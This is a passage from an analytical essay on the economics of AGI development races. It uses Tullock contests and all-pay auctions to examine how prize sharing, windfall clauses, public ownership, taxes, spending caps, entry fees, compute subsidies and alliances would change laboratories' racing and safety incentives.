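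A leader could also trade part of its advantage for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of technological dominance are high, though, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

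## One prize for the winner or a share for everyone

A competitor that is sure of a share in the winner's gains has less to fear from losing, so it has less reason to race. With two contestants, effort depends only on the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's, because each gets at least the loser's prize. In a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, each spends a quarter of the gap. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, each spends 25. If the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, the gap is 40 and each spends 10, which raises each contestant's expected net gain from 25 to 40.

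A smaller gap can also change a decision about safety. In the earlier example of a shared catastrophe, where the winner took the whole 100, cutting corners raised a laboratory's expected winnings from 45 to 48. With a 70–30 split, it lowers them from 45 to 43, because the better chance of winning adds only 4 to the laboratory's average prize instead of 10. If the rival has already cut corners, the laboratory can expect 37 by staying careful and 35 by cutting corners too. Each laboratory therefore does best to be careful whatever the other does.

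### Where the second prize comes from

With three contestants, the effect of a second prize depends on who pays for it and whether the last contestant gets anything. The table gives the combined spending of three equal contestants. In the lottery, each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to their spending, and the runner-up is then drawn from the other two in the same way.

| First, second and third prize | Lottery (*r* = 1) | All-pay auction |
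|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 67 | 100 |
| 70, 30, 0 | 52 | 100 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 100, 30, 0 | 72 | 130 |

In the last row, the 30 is new money, and it makes the contestants spend more. Naudé and Dimitri's second prize, for a system short of AGI, was also new money and raised effort too. With only two contestants, new money slows the race if it goes to the loser. Adding 30 for the loser shrinks the gap between the two prizes to 70, so in the lottery each contestant spends 17.5 instead of 25.

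In an all-pay auction between equal contestants, using part of the first prize to fund a second doesn't change total spending if the last contestant still gets nothing. Spending falls only when the last contestant gets something too, because anyone can collect the last prize by bidding nothing, and competition uses up any gain beyond that. Three AI companies might therefore spend as much competing in a market that supported two of them and ruined the third as in one that supported only the winner.

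### Shares in proportion to effort

Tullock's formula can describe either a lottery for the prize or a division of it. With *r* = 1, two contestants competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, whether one wins it all by lottery or they divide it in proportion to their spending. The prediction that several companies will share the AGI market is therefore no reason to expect them to spend less on the race.

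The race slows only if the shares respond less to effort. With *r* = 0.5, the two contestants spend 12.5 each. If they divide 60 equally and only the other 40 in proportion to spending, they spend 10 each, the same as with the 70–30 split. Proportional division reduces spending only when compared with a more decisive contest, such as an all-pay auction, where they would spend 50 each.

### How to get the most effort from a fixed prize

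Most research on prizes studies how an organiser can get contestants to work harder. In 1902, the statistician Francis Galton asked how best to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2001) revisited the question in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, assuming that contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. In their model, the contestant who makes the most effort wins, and the organiser wants as much total effort as possible.

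Whether a single prize produces the most total effort depends on how the cost of effort rises. Costs are linear if every unit of effort costs the same, convex if each unit costs more than the one before, and concave if each costs less. Moldovanu and Sela prove that a single prize is best when costs are linear or concave. A second prize makes weaker contestants try harder, because second place is within their reach, but it makes the strongest try less, and with linear costs the second effect is always larger. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, each of three contestants has a unit cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Splitting the prize equally between first and second place lowers their total effort by 15 percent.

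With convex costs, several prizes may be better than one. If costs in the same example rise with the square of effort, the organiser should give about 63 percent of the money to the winner and 37 percent to the runner-up.

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, find that more unequal prizes always discourage effort when contestants are identical and have convex costs. *Choosing your own luck* explains why. If the last contestant gets nothing, competition between equals drives profits to zero, so three contestants for a prize of 100 each bear an average cost of 33, however the organiser divides it. A larger first prize makes their efforts more variable, since only a very high effort is likely to win it. When costs are convex, more variable effort raises the cost of any given average effort, so contestants bearing the same average cost of 33 exert less effort on average. If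 costs rise with the square of effort, replacing one prize with two equal ones raises average effort by 11 percent.

The two theorems differ mainly in what contestants know about one another. When costs are linear and all contestants know they are equally able, one prize and two equal prizes produce the same total effort. But Baranski and Goel (2024) show in *The effect of competition in contests* that even slight private differences in ability make the single prize strictly better when costs are linear or concave.

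*From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) cites a 1988 result by Amihai Glazer and Refael Hassin that equal prizes for everyone except the last-placed contestant are best if contestants are risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar of prize money is worth less to them than the one before. In contrast, *Choosing your own luck* finds that if contestants can choose how risky their projects are, as AI laboratories can, no division of the prize produces more effort than winner-take-all, whatever the shape of the cost function.

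### Turning the advice round

For someone who wants less racing, these results give conflicting advice about a second prize. Moldovanu and Sela note that with linear costs, an organiser who may award at most two prizes and wants as little effort as possible should make them equal. But for identical contestants with convex costs, the theorem by Fang and colleagues implies that a single prize produces the least effort. Even then, the single prize reduces only what the contestants achieve, since their average cost is the same under either scheme.

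Giving a prize for last place is a safer way to reduce effort. In all of these models, contestants make no effort if they all get the same prize, and in most of them, shifting value from the other prizes to the last one reduces effort.

One exception concerns contestants who hate disappointment. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, Ryvkin and Wu (2026) measure this aversion by a number θ. If such a contestant has a chance *P* of winning a prize that exceeds the last prize by *d*, that chance is worth (*P* − θ*P*(1 − *P*))*d* to them. With θ = 2, a one-in-four chance of an extra 100 is worth −12.5, so the contestant would rather stay out unless last place paid at least 12.5. Ryvkin and Wu find that when θ is above 1, an organiser who wants more effort should pay something for last place, because this draws contestants in. That reason presumably doesn't apply to companies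 already spending billions on AI.

A bigger problem is that a guaranteed share attracts entrants even if they don't mind risk. In the earlier Tullock contest with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five contestants entered and spent all 100 on entering and competing. If all entrants divide 60 of the prize equally and compete only for the other 40, fifteen enter. They spend 37 on competing and 60 on entering, so total spending falls only to 97. To avoid this, the share has to go to outsiders as well, or someone has to limit entry.

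### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal to share the AGI prize is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* describes it as an advance commitment by AI firms to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the example of a clause triggered by profits of 1 percent of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion a year. In a forum discussion also titled *The Windfall Clause*, one participant thought the top rate in the proposal's own example, 50 percent, was far too low.

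The windfall clause was originally meant to distribute wealth fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to study whether the clause would also make the race safer. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level *q*, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. A firm receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. If there is a disaster, every firm receives 0.

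Suppose that *e* is 0.5 and both firms know that the leader's capability is 0.25 higher. Losing to a leader with safety *q* is worth 0.5*q* to the follower, so the follower would cut its own safety to as little as 0.5*q* to win. The leader stays ahead only if its lead of 0.25 covers the difference between *q* and 0.5*q*, so its *q* can be at most 0.5, and it wins with a 50 percent risk of disaster.

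If the winner has to donate 62.5 percent of the prize, and donating all of it would be worth 0.6 to each firm, a safe win is worth 0.75 and a safe loss 0.56. The follower would now cut its safety only to three quarters of the leader's, and the leader is far enough ahead to win at full safety despite that cut, so the risk of disaster disappears. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though it gives away most of the prize, and the follower's rises from 0.25 to 0.56.

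Firms may also sign before they know who is ahead. In the main example of Bova and colleagues, two firms face an average disaster risk of 23 percent without a clause. They would agree to donate the whole prize if they valued the donation at 0.58 or more. With five firms the risk is 45 percent, and they would agree at any value above about 0.33, even though a rival's safe win is worth 0.5 to them. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous because they have more to gain from safety.

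To stop firms from waiting for others to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway only loses by signing, though. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, and conclude that the commitment is credible. But that finding covers only the period before anyone wins. A firm that has already won safely would gain by keeping the money, and they acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

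In Gan's model, paying part of the prize to rivals reduces risk more than giving it to charity, because rivals then have more to lose in a catastrophe. If the winner in the baseline had to divide half the prize equally among all three laboratories, the prize would shrink from half to a quarter of the industry's value. This would cut research to 8 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. If the same half went to a charity that the laboratories didn't care about, Gan's racing condition implies that research would be above 11 percent and the risk above 53 percent. In a model of when to deploy AGI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that an equal split between rivals eliminates the rush to deploy.

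### Public stakes in AI companies

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern public ownership. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the stock of AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that 50 percent was too much but supported the general idea, and President Trump has also shown interest. Sanders's plan includes a sovereign wealth fund that would pay dividends and support public needs such as housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Morin (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Altman offered roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $43 billion, with other American developers giving up similar shares.

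Public stakes in the laboratories would spread the wealth, but they might not slow the race, because shareholders bear part of a company's costs as well as receiving part of its gains. If the public owns half of two laboratories competing for a prize of 100, the private owners get half of the prize and bear half of the spending, so each laboratory still does best to spend 25. A clause that took half of the winner's prize without refunding any costs would cut each laboratory's spending to 12.5. A public owner could still use its votes to insist on caution.

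Laboratories could reduce the incentive to race by owning parts of one another. If two laboratories each gave the other's owners 30 percent of their stock, each would spend about 14 instead of 25, because a win by one would also enrich the owners of the other. Competition authorities might object, since the arrangement would also weaken competition for customers.

### Limits on sharing the AGI prize

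The organiser of a research contest can choose the prizes, but nobody sets the prize for AGI. That prize depends on what customers will pay, what investors expect and what armed forces can do with the technology. A government can change it only indirectly, for instance by imposing taxes or requiring the winner to license its system.

Promises to share also have to be believable. Suppose two laboratories agree that the winner of a prize of 100 will hand over 30, but both think there is an even chance that the winner will refuse. The average gap between winning and losing is then 70 instead of 40, and each laboratory spends 17.5 instead of 10. Swapping equity before the race would help because each laboratory would already own part of the other's gains, although a sufficiently powerful winner might ignore its shareholders too.

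Bova and colleagues assume that firms can divide the prize even if it consists of economic power. The prestige of being first is harder to divide than money. If prestige makes up 40 of a prize of 100, two laboratories that share all the money equally still compete for the 40 and spend 10 each. Military superiority is harder still to share, because a country loses it by giving its rival an equally powerful system.

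## Caps, taxes, entry fees and subsidies

Governments cannot easily change what AGI is worth, but they can make racing more expensive, limit it, or pay for safer development. Some of these measures have unexpected effects; a limit on spending, for example, can make contestants spend more.

### Taxes on effort and on the prize

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, where each would spend 25 on research without a tax. If a government puts a 100 percent tax on research spending, each laboratory's total outlay is still 25, but half of it goes to tax and only 12.5 to research. A 50 percent tax on the prize also halves research, because effort is proportional to what the winner keeps.

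| | Research by each laboratory | Tax revenue | Each laboratory's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 percent tax on effort | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 percent tax on the prize | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

The tax on effort costs the laboratories nothing on average, because each still has an even chance of winning and they pay in tax what they would otherwise have spent trying to outdo each other. They should therefore object to it less than to a tax on the prize, such as Naudé and Dimitri's tax on unfriendly AGI.

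Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, find conditions under which a tax raises money without burdening the contestants, and others under which it does not reduce effort. A tax on profits can leave effort unchanged if laboratories can deduct all their research spending, win or lose, because the government then bears part of their costs, as it would with a public stake. If only the winner can deduct its spending, a 50 percent tax cuts what each laboratory spends from 25 to 20. A company like Alphabet can deduct failed research from its other profits, but a laboratory with no other business may never earn a profit to deduct it from. A profit tax would therefore slow the independent laboratory more than Alphabet.

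A tax on effort also has to fall on the kind of effort that causes the danger. This is a problem when the danger comes from skipped safety tests, which a government cannot tax as it can tax chips.

### Entry fees

An entry fee affects a contest by changing how many contestants enter. It does not change how hard a given set of contestants compete, because they have already paid it when they choose their effort. In the earlier contest for 100 with an entry cost of 4, five laboratories entered and their combined spending equalled the prize. If a government adds a fee of 21, only two enter. They spend 50 on competing and 8 on the original entry cost, and the government collects 42. The resources used up fall from 100 to 58, although each entrant spends 25 on competing instead of 16.

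Raising the fee excludes laboratories in steps. A fee of 1 or 2 keeps out one laboratory, any fee from 3 to 7 keeps out two, and a fee above 21 leaves a single laboratory that can win with almost no effort. A government that misjudged the costs of entry could easily end up with a monopoly. In an all-pay auction between equals, nobody expects a profit, so even a tiny fee keeps somebody out at least some of the time.

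Regulation can act as an entry fee if complying with it costs every company about the same. But a government can spend the revenue from a fee on something else, which it can't do with the money companies spend on lawyers and paperwork.

### How a cap can raise spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) studies an all-pay auction with a cap on bids. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 to the stronger contestant and 40 to the weaker, and without a cap they bid 20 and 8 on average. With a cap of 18, both bid exactly 18, which raises the total from 28 to 36.

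Without the cap, the weaker contestant often stays out because the stronger can always outbid it. With the cap at 18, the weaker can match the stronger's highest bid and win half the time. It values the prize at 40, so an even chance of winning is worth 20, more than its bid. The stronger contestant would like to bid 19 but can't, and if it bid less than 18 it would lose for certain. The cap lowers the stronger's average bid only from 20 to 18, while raising the weaker's from 8 to 18.

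| Cap | Expected total spending | Stronger contestant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 80% |
| 30 | 28 | 80% |
| 18 | 36 | 50% |
| 14 | 28 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |

A cap of 30 changes the distribution of bids but not their averages. The stronger contestant bids exactly 30 half the time and otherwise bids between 0 and 20. Only caps between 14 and 20 raise spending, and a cap below 14 reduces it. If both contestants value the prize equally, no cap raises spending.

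A cap can also bring in contestants who would otherwise stay out. For example, a third contestant who values the prize at 38 would bid nothing without a cap. With a cap of 12, all three bid 12, because a one-in-three chance of winning 38 is worth slightly more than 12. They spend 36 in total, whereas the first two alone would have spent 24. Using a different model of lobbying, *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* similarly reports that laws limiting contributions increased the number of political action committees in American states, although very strict limits reduced it.

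Che and Gale suggest that limiting each firm's research spending could likewise raise total research and bring an invention sooner. This depends on the contest being very decisive. In a Tullock contest with *r* = 1 and the same valuations of 100 and 40, the stronger contestant spends about 20.4 and the weaker 8.2. A cap of 18 lowers the stronger's spending to 18 but raises the weaker's only to 8.8, so the total falls from 28.6 to 26.8. The total falls because the weaker contestant's best response makes it equal to the square root of the product of 40 and the stronger's spending.

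### Caps that contestants can exceed at a cost

Kaplan and Wettstein objected in a 2006 comment that real caps are rarely rigid. After the 1999 Israeli elections, Ehud Barak's party was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law. American baseball teams can exceed the salary cap by paying a luxury tax. The University of Oregon obeyed the strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a locker room for its football team.

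If contestants can exceed a cap at some extra cost, and that cost is the same for both, the cap does not change their chances of winning or the amount they expect to pay. Each contestant in effect chooses how much to pay in total, including any fine. Whoever pays more still makes the higher bid, so the contest over payments is the same as before. The cap changes only how much of the payment goes into the bid. With valuations of 100 and 40, a cap of 18, and a fine of one dollar for every dollar above the cap, the contestants together still pay 28 on average, but about 4 of that goes on fines and 24 on bids. The cap then works like a tax on high bids and reduces average bidding, as someone who wants less racing would hope.

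Che and Gale (2006) replied that a cap, rigid or not, raises total costs whenever it narrows the gap between the contestants. They agreed that a fine paid in money does not narrow the gap, even if one contestant raises money more cheaply than the other. A penalty such as prison does, because it adds the same amount to both contestants' costs, which reduces the stronger one's proportional advantage.

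For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 to both contestants, and each unit of effort costs the stronger one 1 and the weaker one 2.5. Without a cap, their costs total 40 on average. Now suppose there is a cap of 18 units, and each unit above it brings a risk of punishment equivalent to an extra cost of 1. By Che and Gale's formula, the average total cost rises to 49. Total effort stays at about 28 units on average, so in this case the penalty raises costs but doesn't speed up the race.

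Their other case is a cap on money when contestants can also compete in ways the cap does not cover. The contestant that relies more on money has to switch to a less efficient way of competing, and its rival gets closer. A limit on computing power could do this to a laboratory whose main advantage is its data centres, if its rival depends more on clever researchers and was already under the limit.

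Che and Gale's result also depends on what happens when both contestants bid the maximum. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that different tie-breaking rules lead to different equilibria. If ties always went to the stronger contestant in the main example, a cap of 18 would cut expected spending from 28 to about 16, because the weaker contestant could no longer win a tie at the cap. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) finds that when the politician awarding the prize prefers one side, tightening a cap that already binds always reduces expected spending. This case seems closer to AI, where two laboratories with the same computing power would probably not have the same chance of winning, since one usually has better methods.

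A government also has to choose the cap without knowing exactly what the prize is worth to each side. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in particular cases but always lowers expected spending, as calculated before the valuations are known. Che and Gale's result is therefore a reason to avoid a cap that barely restrains the leader, but a weak argument against strict caps.

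### Minimum standards

Instead of limiting effort, an organiser can refuse the prize to anyone whose performance falls below a standard. The Netflix Prize, for instance, required an algorithm at least 10 percent better than Netflix's own at predicting film ratings. Drugov and colleagues model performance as effort plus luck and ask which standard makes identical contestants work hardest.

Extra effort matters only to a contestant who would otherwise have narrowly missed the prize. A standard gives contestants another way to narrowly miss it, so it acts like an additional rival whose performance never varies. The best place for the standard is provably at a *mode* of performance, a level around which results cluster, because a little extra effort is most likely to make the difference there.

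Suppose two equal contestants have costs that rise with the square of effort, and the probability density of luck peaks at zero and falls linearly to a limit on either side. Setting a minimum standard that each contestant meets half the time then raises effort by a quarter, even though neither meets it a quarter of the time. No vehicle met the standard in the American military's 2004 race for driverless cars, where the best covered 7.32 of the 142 miles.

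A minimum standard for capability would therefore be a poor way to reduce racing. A minimum standard for safety could make good use of the same effect, since laboratories near the pass mark would have a strong incentive to do more safety work, though those sure to pass or fail would have little. Because the model includes only one kind of effort, it cannot show whether the extra safety work would replace capability research or add to it.

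### Compute prices and the safety tax

A tax on computing power makes safety research more expensive along with everything else. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study when this helps. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses *x* for performance and *z* for safety, its performance is

*y* = *Bx*ᵝ,

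and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

*s* = *Az*ᵅ/*y*ᶿ.

If *s* is 9, for example, the odds are 9 to 1 and the developer has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its safety and performance research are, while α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing power. The chance of winning is the developer's share of total performance, so this is a Tullock contest in *x* with *r* = β. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses *d* if there is one.

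Of the exponents, θ matters most for policy. A 1 percent improvement in performance lowers the odds of safety by about θ percent, so a high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one. If only safe systems perform well in the market, as may be true of self-driving cars, θ can be zero or negative.

When two developers are identical, a higher price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, because doubling both *x* and *z* multiplies the odds of safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of safety. Doubling their computing power without changing how they divide it lowers that chance to 86 percent if θ is 2, but raises it to 91 percent if θ is 0.5. A tax on computing power would therefore improve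 safety in the first case and reduce it in the second.

### Which developer to subsidise

A government might instead subsidise one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the other developers become practically unable to compete and the favoured one can devote its cheap computing power to safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely, because they give the developer more computing power to race with while its rivals are still a threat. Even a large subsidy can fail if the developer wants better performance for reasons other than beating rivals, such as having AGI sooner, since it would then keep improving performance without any competition.

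Which developer should receive a moderate subsidy depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which is twice as productive at performance research, and offer computing power at half price. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better than subsidising the stronger. Both are willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap would force the weaker one to skimp on it to keep up. If θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and narrowing the gap makes them more reluctant. It is then better to subsidise the stronger one, which can spend more on safety once it is further ahead. If θ is higher still, the best policy is no subsidy.

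If only the winner can cause a disaster, favouring the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case where safety and performance conflict.

Whether a government should favour the more careful of two developers can depend on how far they disagree about the difficulty of achieving safety. Suppose they differ only in this belief, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising the one that thinks safety is harder is better if the disagreement is large enough, but if it is small, this can do more harm than giving the same subsidy to the rival.

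When the careful developer is instead the one that considers a disaster worse, subsidising its less worried rival is often better. The rival responds to pressure by cutting safety, while the careful developer would not cut it much anyway, so relieving the pressure on the rival does more for safety.

These findings come from numerical solutions. Jensen and colleagues tested each claim at many combinations of values and accepted it if it held at all of them, which they acknowledge is not a proof. In their model, developers cannot leave the race, and each chooses only once.

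The larger obstacle is that a government would need to know θ. Researchers have measured how performance grows with computing power, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety changes with it. One study they cite found that helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as language models get larger. This mildly supports making computing power cheap, but harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence of whether anyone could control an AGI.

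A subsidy for safety research alone would avoid much of this, but a laboratory could claim the subsidy and shift its own chips to capability research, since the same chips can do both. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheap computing power in return for a committed level of safety, though someone would have to check that the laboratory kept its commitment.

### Limits on computing power and on the growth of capabilities

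In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), other heads of American AI companies soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

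The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress released in draft on 2 December 2026, would let the government impose such limits. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a limit on total computing power would also restrict safety research, so it would have the same weakness as a compute tax when θ is low. A limit on capabilities would let a laboratory put the rest of its computing power into safety, but it is harder to enforce, because someone has to measure capabilities and a laboratory might hide them. The draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, which should make hiding capabilities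 harder.

Che and Gale's perverse result is most likely if every laboratory faces the same cap, the cap only slightly restrains the leader, and computing power largely decides who wins. Setting a separate cap for each laboratory could avoid it. In an all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 40, capping the stronger contestant at 18 and the weaker at 7 would reduce expected total spending from 28 to less than 7, because the stronger would only have to beat a bid of 7. But such caps would protect the leader's position, and its competitors would surely contest them.

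The effect of a limit also depends on the penalty for breaking it. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office (2026) says that the bill will include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. If a laboratory can pay a fine and carry on, Kaplan and Wettstein's analysis suggests that the limit will work as a tax. It will slow the race somewhat, but a laboratory that expects trillions of dollars from AGI could treat the fine as a business expense. An order that stops the laboratory from using its model comes much closer to a rigid cap, because it takes away the prize.

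Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the limits applied to growth from the level each company had reached by then, companies would have a reason to race harder in the meantime.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would act partly as a minimum standard and partly as an entry fee. The standard could encourage safety work. The fee would help only if having fewer laboratories made the race safer, which is true in some models but not others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limits on resources also help only when the number of firms is above a critical level.

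None of these American measures would bind a foreign laboratory, so a spending cap can slow the race but make the domestic laboratory likely to lose it. Suppose a domestic and a foreign laboratory are equally good and compete for a prize worth 100 in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1. If the domestic one may spend only 10, the foreign one cuts its spending from 25 to 22 and wins 68 percent of the time. In an all-pay auction, the same cap reduces their average total spending from 100 to 10, but the foreign laboratory wins almost every time.

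A cap on a domestic leader can make a foreign follower speed up. In the earlier example, where a dollar spent by the leader is four times as effective, each laboratory spends 16 and the leader wins 80 percent of the time. If the leader may spend only 4, the follower raises its spending to 24 and wins 60 percent of the time. If the danger comes from whichever laboratory wins, and the follower is much less careful, the cap could increase the risk even though total spending falls.

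An agreement that bound both countries would avoid this, but its limits could change how much each side invests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of verified restraint between countries, takes the growth of computing power as given but acknowledges that slower development could alter the incentive to invest. Investment during a treaty could change how long a follower needs to catch up. A country that kept building data centres while obeying a limit on research could race much faster if the agreement collapsed.

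## Alliances and teams

Laboratories and states can also race as partners, pooling money, chips or researchers against a common rival. Economists model this as a contest between groups, in which each member pays for its own effort while a win benefits all of them. Members therefore tend to *free-ride*, leaving the work to the others. This hurts the alliance's chances of winning, but it lowers the total effort that goes into the race.

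### Why members hold back

Suppose two alliances of ten states compete in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, and winning is worth 10 to every member of the winning alliance, perhaps because it makes them all safer. The ten allies together stand to gain 100, but each member considers only its own 10 when deciding how much to spend. Each alliance therefore spends only 2.5 in total, as much as a single state would in a contest with one rival for a prize of 10. If each alliance acted as one contestant, it would spend 25. Doubling the membership would not raise the 2.5, because each member would still gain only 10.

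Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, studied contests for benefits that everyone in a group enjoys in full. Because the public spends so little competing for such benefits, Katz and colleagues suggest that governments provide them to win votes rather than in response to lobbying.

If some members of an alliance value winning more than others, only those who value it most contribute. Suppose one ally gains $11 from a win and the others gain $10 each. The first ally spends until another dollar brings it one dollar of expected gain. That dollar would bring any of the others only 91 cents, so they spend nothing unless the first ally runs out of money. NATO is a milder example. According to *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1966 that large members, especially the United States, paid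 a disproportionate share of the alliance's military spending.

### Dividing the prize among members

Profits are different because members must divide them. Suppose ten laboratories form two teams of five to compete for a prize of 100, which the winning team divides equally. Each member gets 20 if its team wins, so each team spends 5, as a single contestant would for a prize of 20. The two teams together spend 10, whereas ten independent laboratories would spend 90.

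A team can restore the incentive to work by giving larger shares to members who contribute more. *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan 1991) relates total spending to the number and size of the groups and to how they divide the prize. Under one rule in the paper, a group divides part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort. If both teams divide everything by effort, a laboratory's expected share of the prize equals its share of the spending by all ten laboratories, so the teams make no difference and total spending returns to 90. If they divide half by effort and half equally, total spending is 50.

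Each team has an incentive to reward its members' effort. When both teams divide the prize equally among their members, every laboratory expects a net gain of 9. If one team starts dividing a quarter of the prize by effort, its spending rises from 5 to 20. The other team then does best to spend nothing, and each member of the first team expects a net gain of 16. The losing team therefore has a reason to copy the rule. Bloch reports a proof by Sanghack Lee that when two groups of equal size choose their rules strategically, both divide the prize entirely by effort. In the example, each laboratory then expects a net gain of only 1.

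How an AI consortium divides ownership could matter as much as who belongs to it. If partners received shares in proportion to the chips they contributed, they would have much the same reason to race as independent laboratories. Fixed shares would give them less reason to race, but the consortium would then do badly against one that rewarded contributions.

### When larger groups win more often

Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are more effective because their members free-ride less. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that whether small groups are more effective depends on how the cost of effort rises and on how much of the prize must be divided among the members.

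If a member's cost rises with its effort raised to the power *c*, a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one when more than a fraction 2 − *c* of each member's gain comes from benefits that all members enjoy in full. For example, if *c* is 1.5, more than half of the gain must come from such benefits. If *c* is above 2, the larger group is always more likely to win, even when its members must divide the whole prize.

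The table shows the chance that a group of four beats a lone rival in two cases. In the first, the group's members divide the prize, which is worth the same in total to the group as to the rival. In the second, each member enjoys the whole prize and values it as much as the rival does.

| How cost rises with effort | Group divides the prize | Every member enjoys it in full |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*c* = 1) | 20% | 50% |
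| *c* = 1.5 | 39% | 61% |
| With the square (*c* = 2) | 50% | 67% |
| With the cube (*c* = 3) | 61% | 72% |

When each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, the larger group has an advantage because it can spread the work so that each member does only the least costly part. Esteban and Ray think costs usually rise this way. Time is limited, and an organisation that cannot borrow freely has to take money from increasingly valuable uses. This suggests that pooling would help a group of medium-sized states, which would have to cut other programmes to pay for data centres, more than it would help companies with plenty of cash.

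A group's better chance of winning does not make its members better off. In the bottom row, each member of the group has a 61 percent chance of a quarter of the prize, while the rival has a 39 percent chance of all of it. Esteban and Ray prove that when groups must divide prizes of equal size, members of larger groups always expect less.

### The alliance puzzle

It is hard to explain why anyone joins an alliance, since allies spend less and have to share what they win. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) models the simplest case, where two of three equal rivals ally against the third.

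With a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, three separate contestants each expect a net gain of 11, or *V*/9, as before. Now suppose that two of them ally, but will fight each other for the prize if they win. Each would expect a net gain of 25 from that fight, so beating the outsider is worth only 25 to each ally, while winning is worth 100 to the outsider. The allies spend 4 between them and the outsider spends 16, so the allies win 20 percent of the time. Each ally expects 0.2 × 25 − 2 = 3, and the outsider expects 0.8 × 100 − 16 = 64.

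If the allies agree to divide the prize equally, winning is worth 50 to each of them instead of 25. The alliance then wins a third of the time, and each ally expects 11, the same as without an alliance. To do better, the allies also have to control each other's spending, so that they compete as a single contestant.

| | Each ally expects | Outsider expects | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
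| No alliance | 11 | 11 | 67 |
| Allies fight over the winnings | 3 | 64 | 30 |
| Allies agree to divide equally | 11 | 44 | 33 |
| Allies also control spending jointly | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

The last column includes any fight between the allies. The alliance that serves its members worst reduces racing most, and making it work better brings back much of the spending. Even the most effective alliance in the table spends less in total than three separate rivals, because it acts like a merger and leaves only two contestants. Real people may free-ride less, since allies in Ke and colleagues' experiments contributed far more than the theory predicts.

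### Pacts that include everyone

If all three rivals shared the prize without racing, each would get 33, more than any ally gets in the table. Bloch finds that the stability of such a pact depends on what the remaining members do when one leaves. If the pact collapses, a member that leaves expects only 11, so it would rather stay. If the other two remain allies and divide the prize equally, leaving brings 44 when they free-ride on each other, but only 25 when they control their spending jointly.

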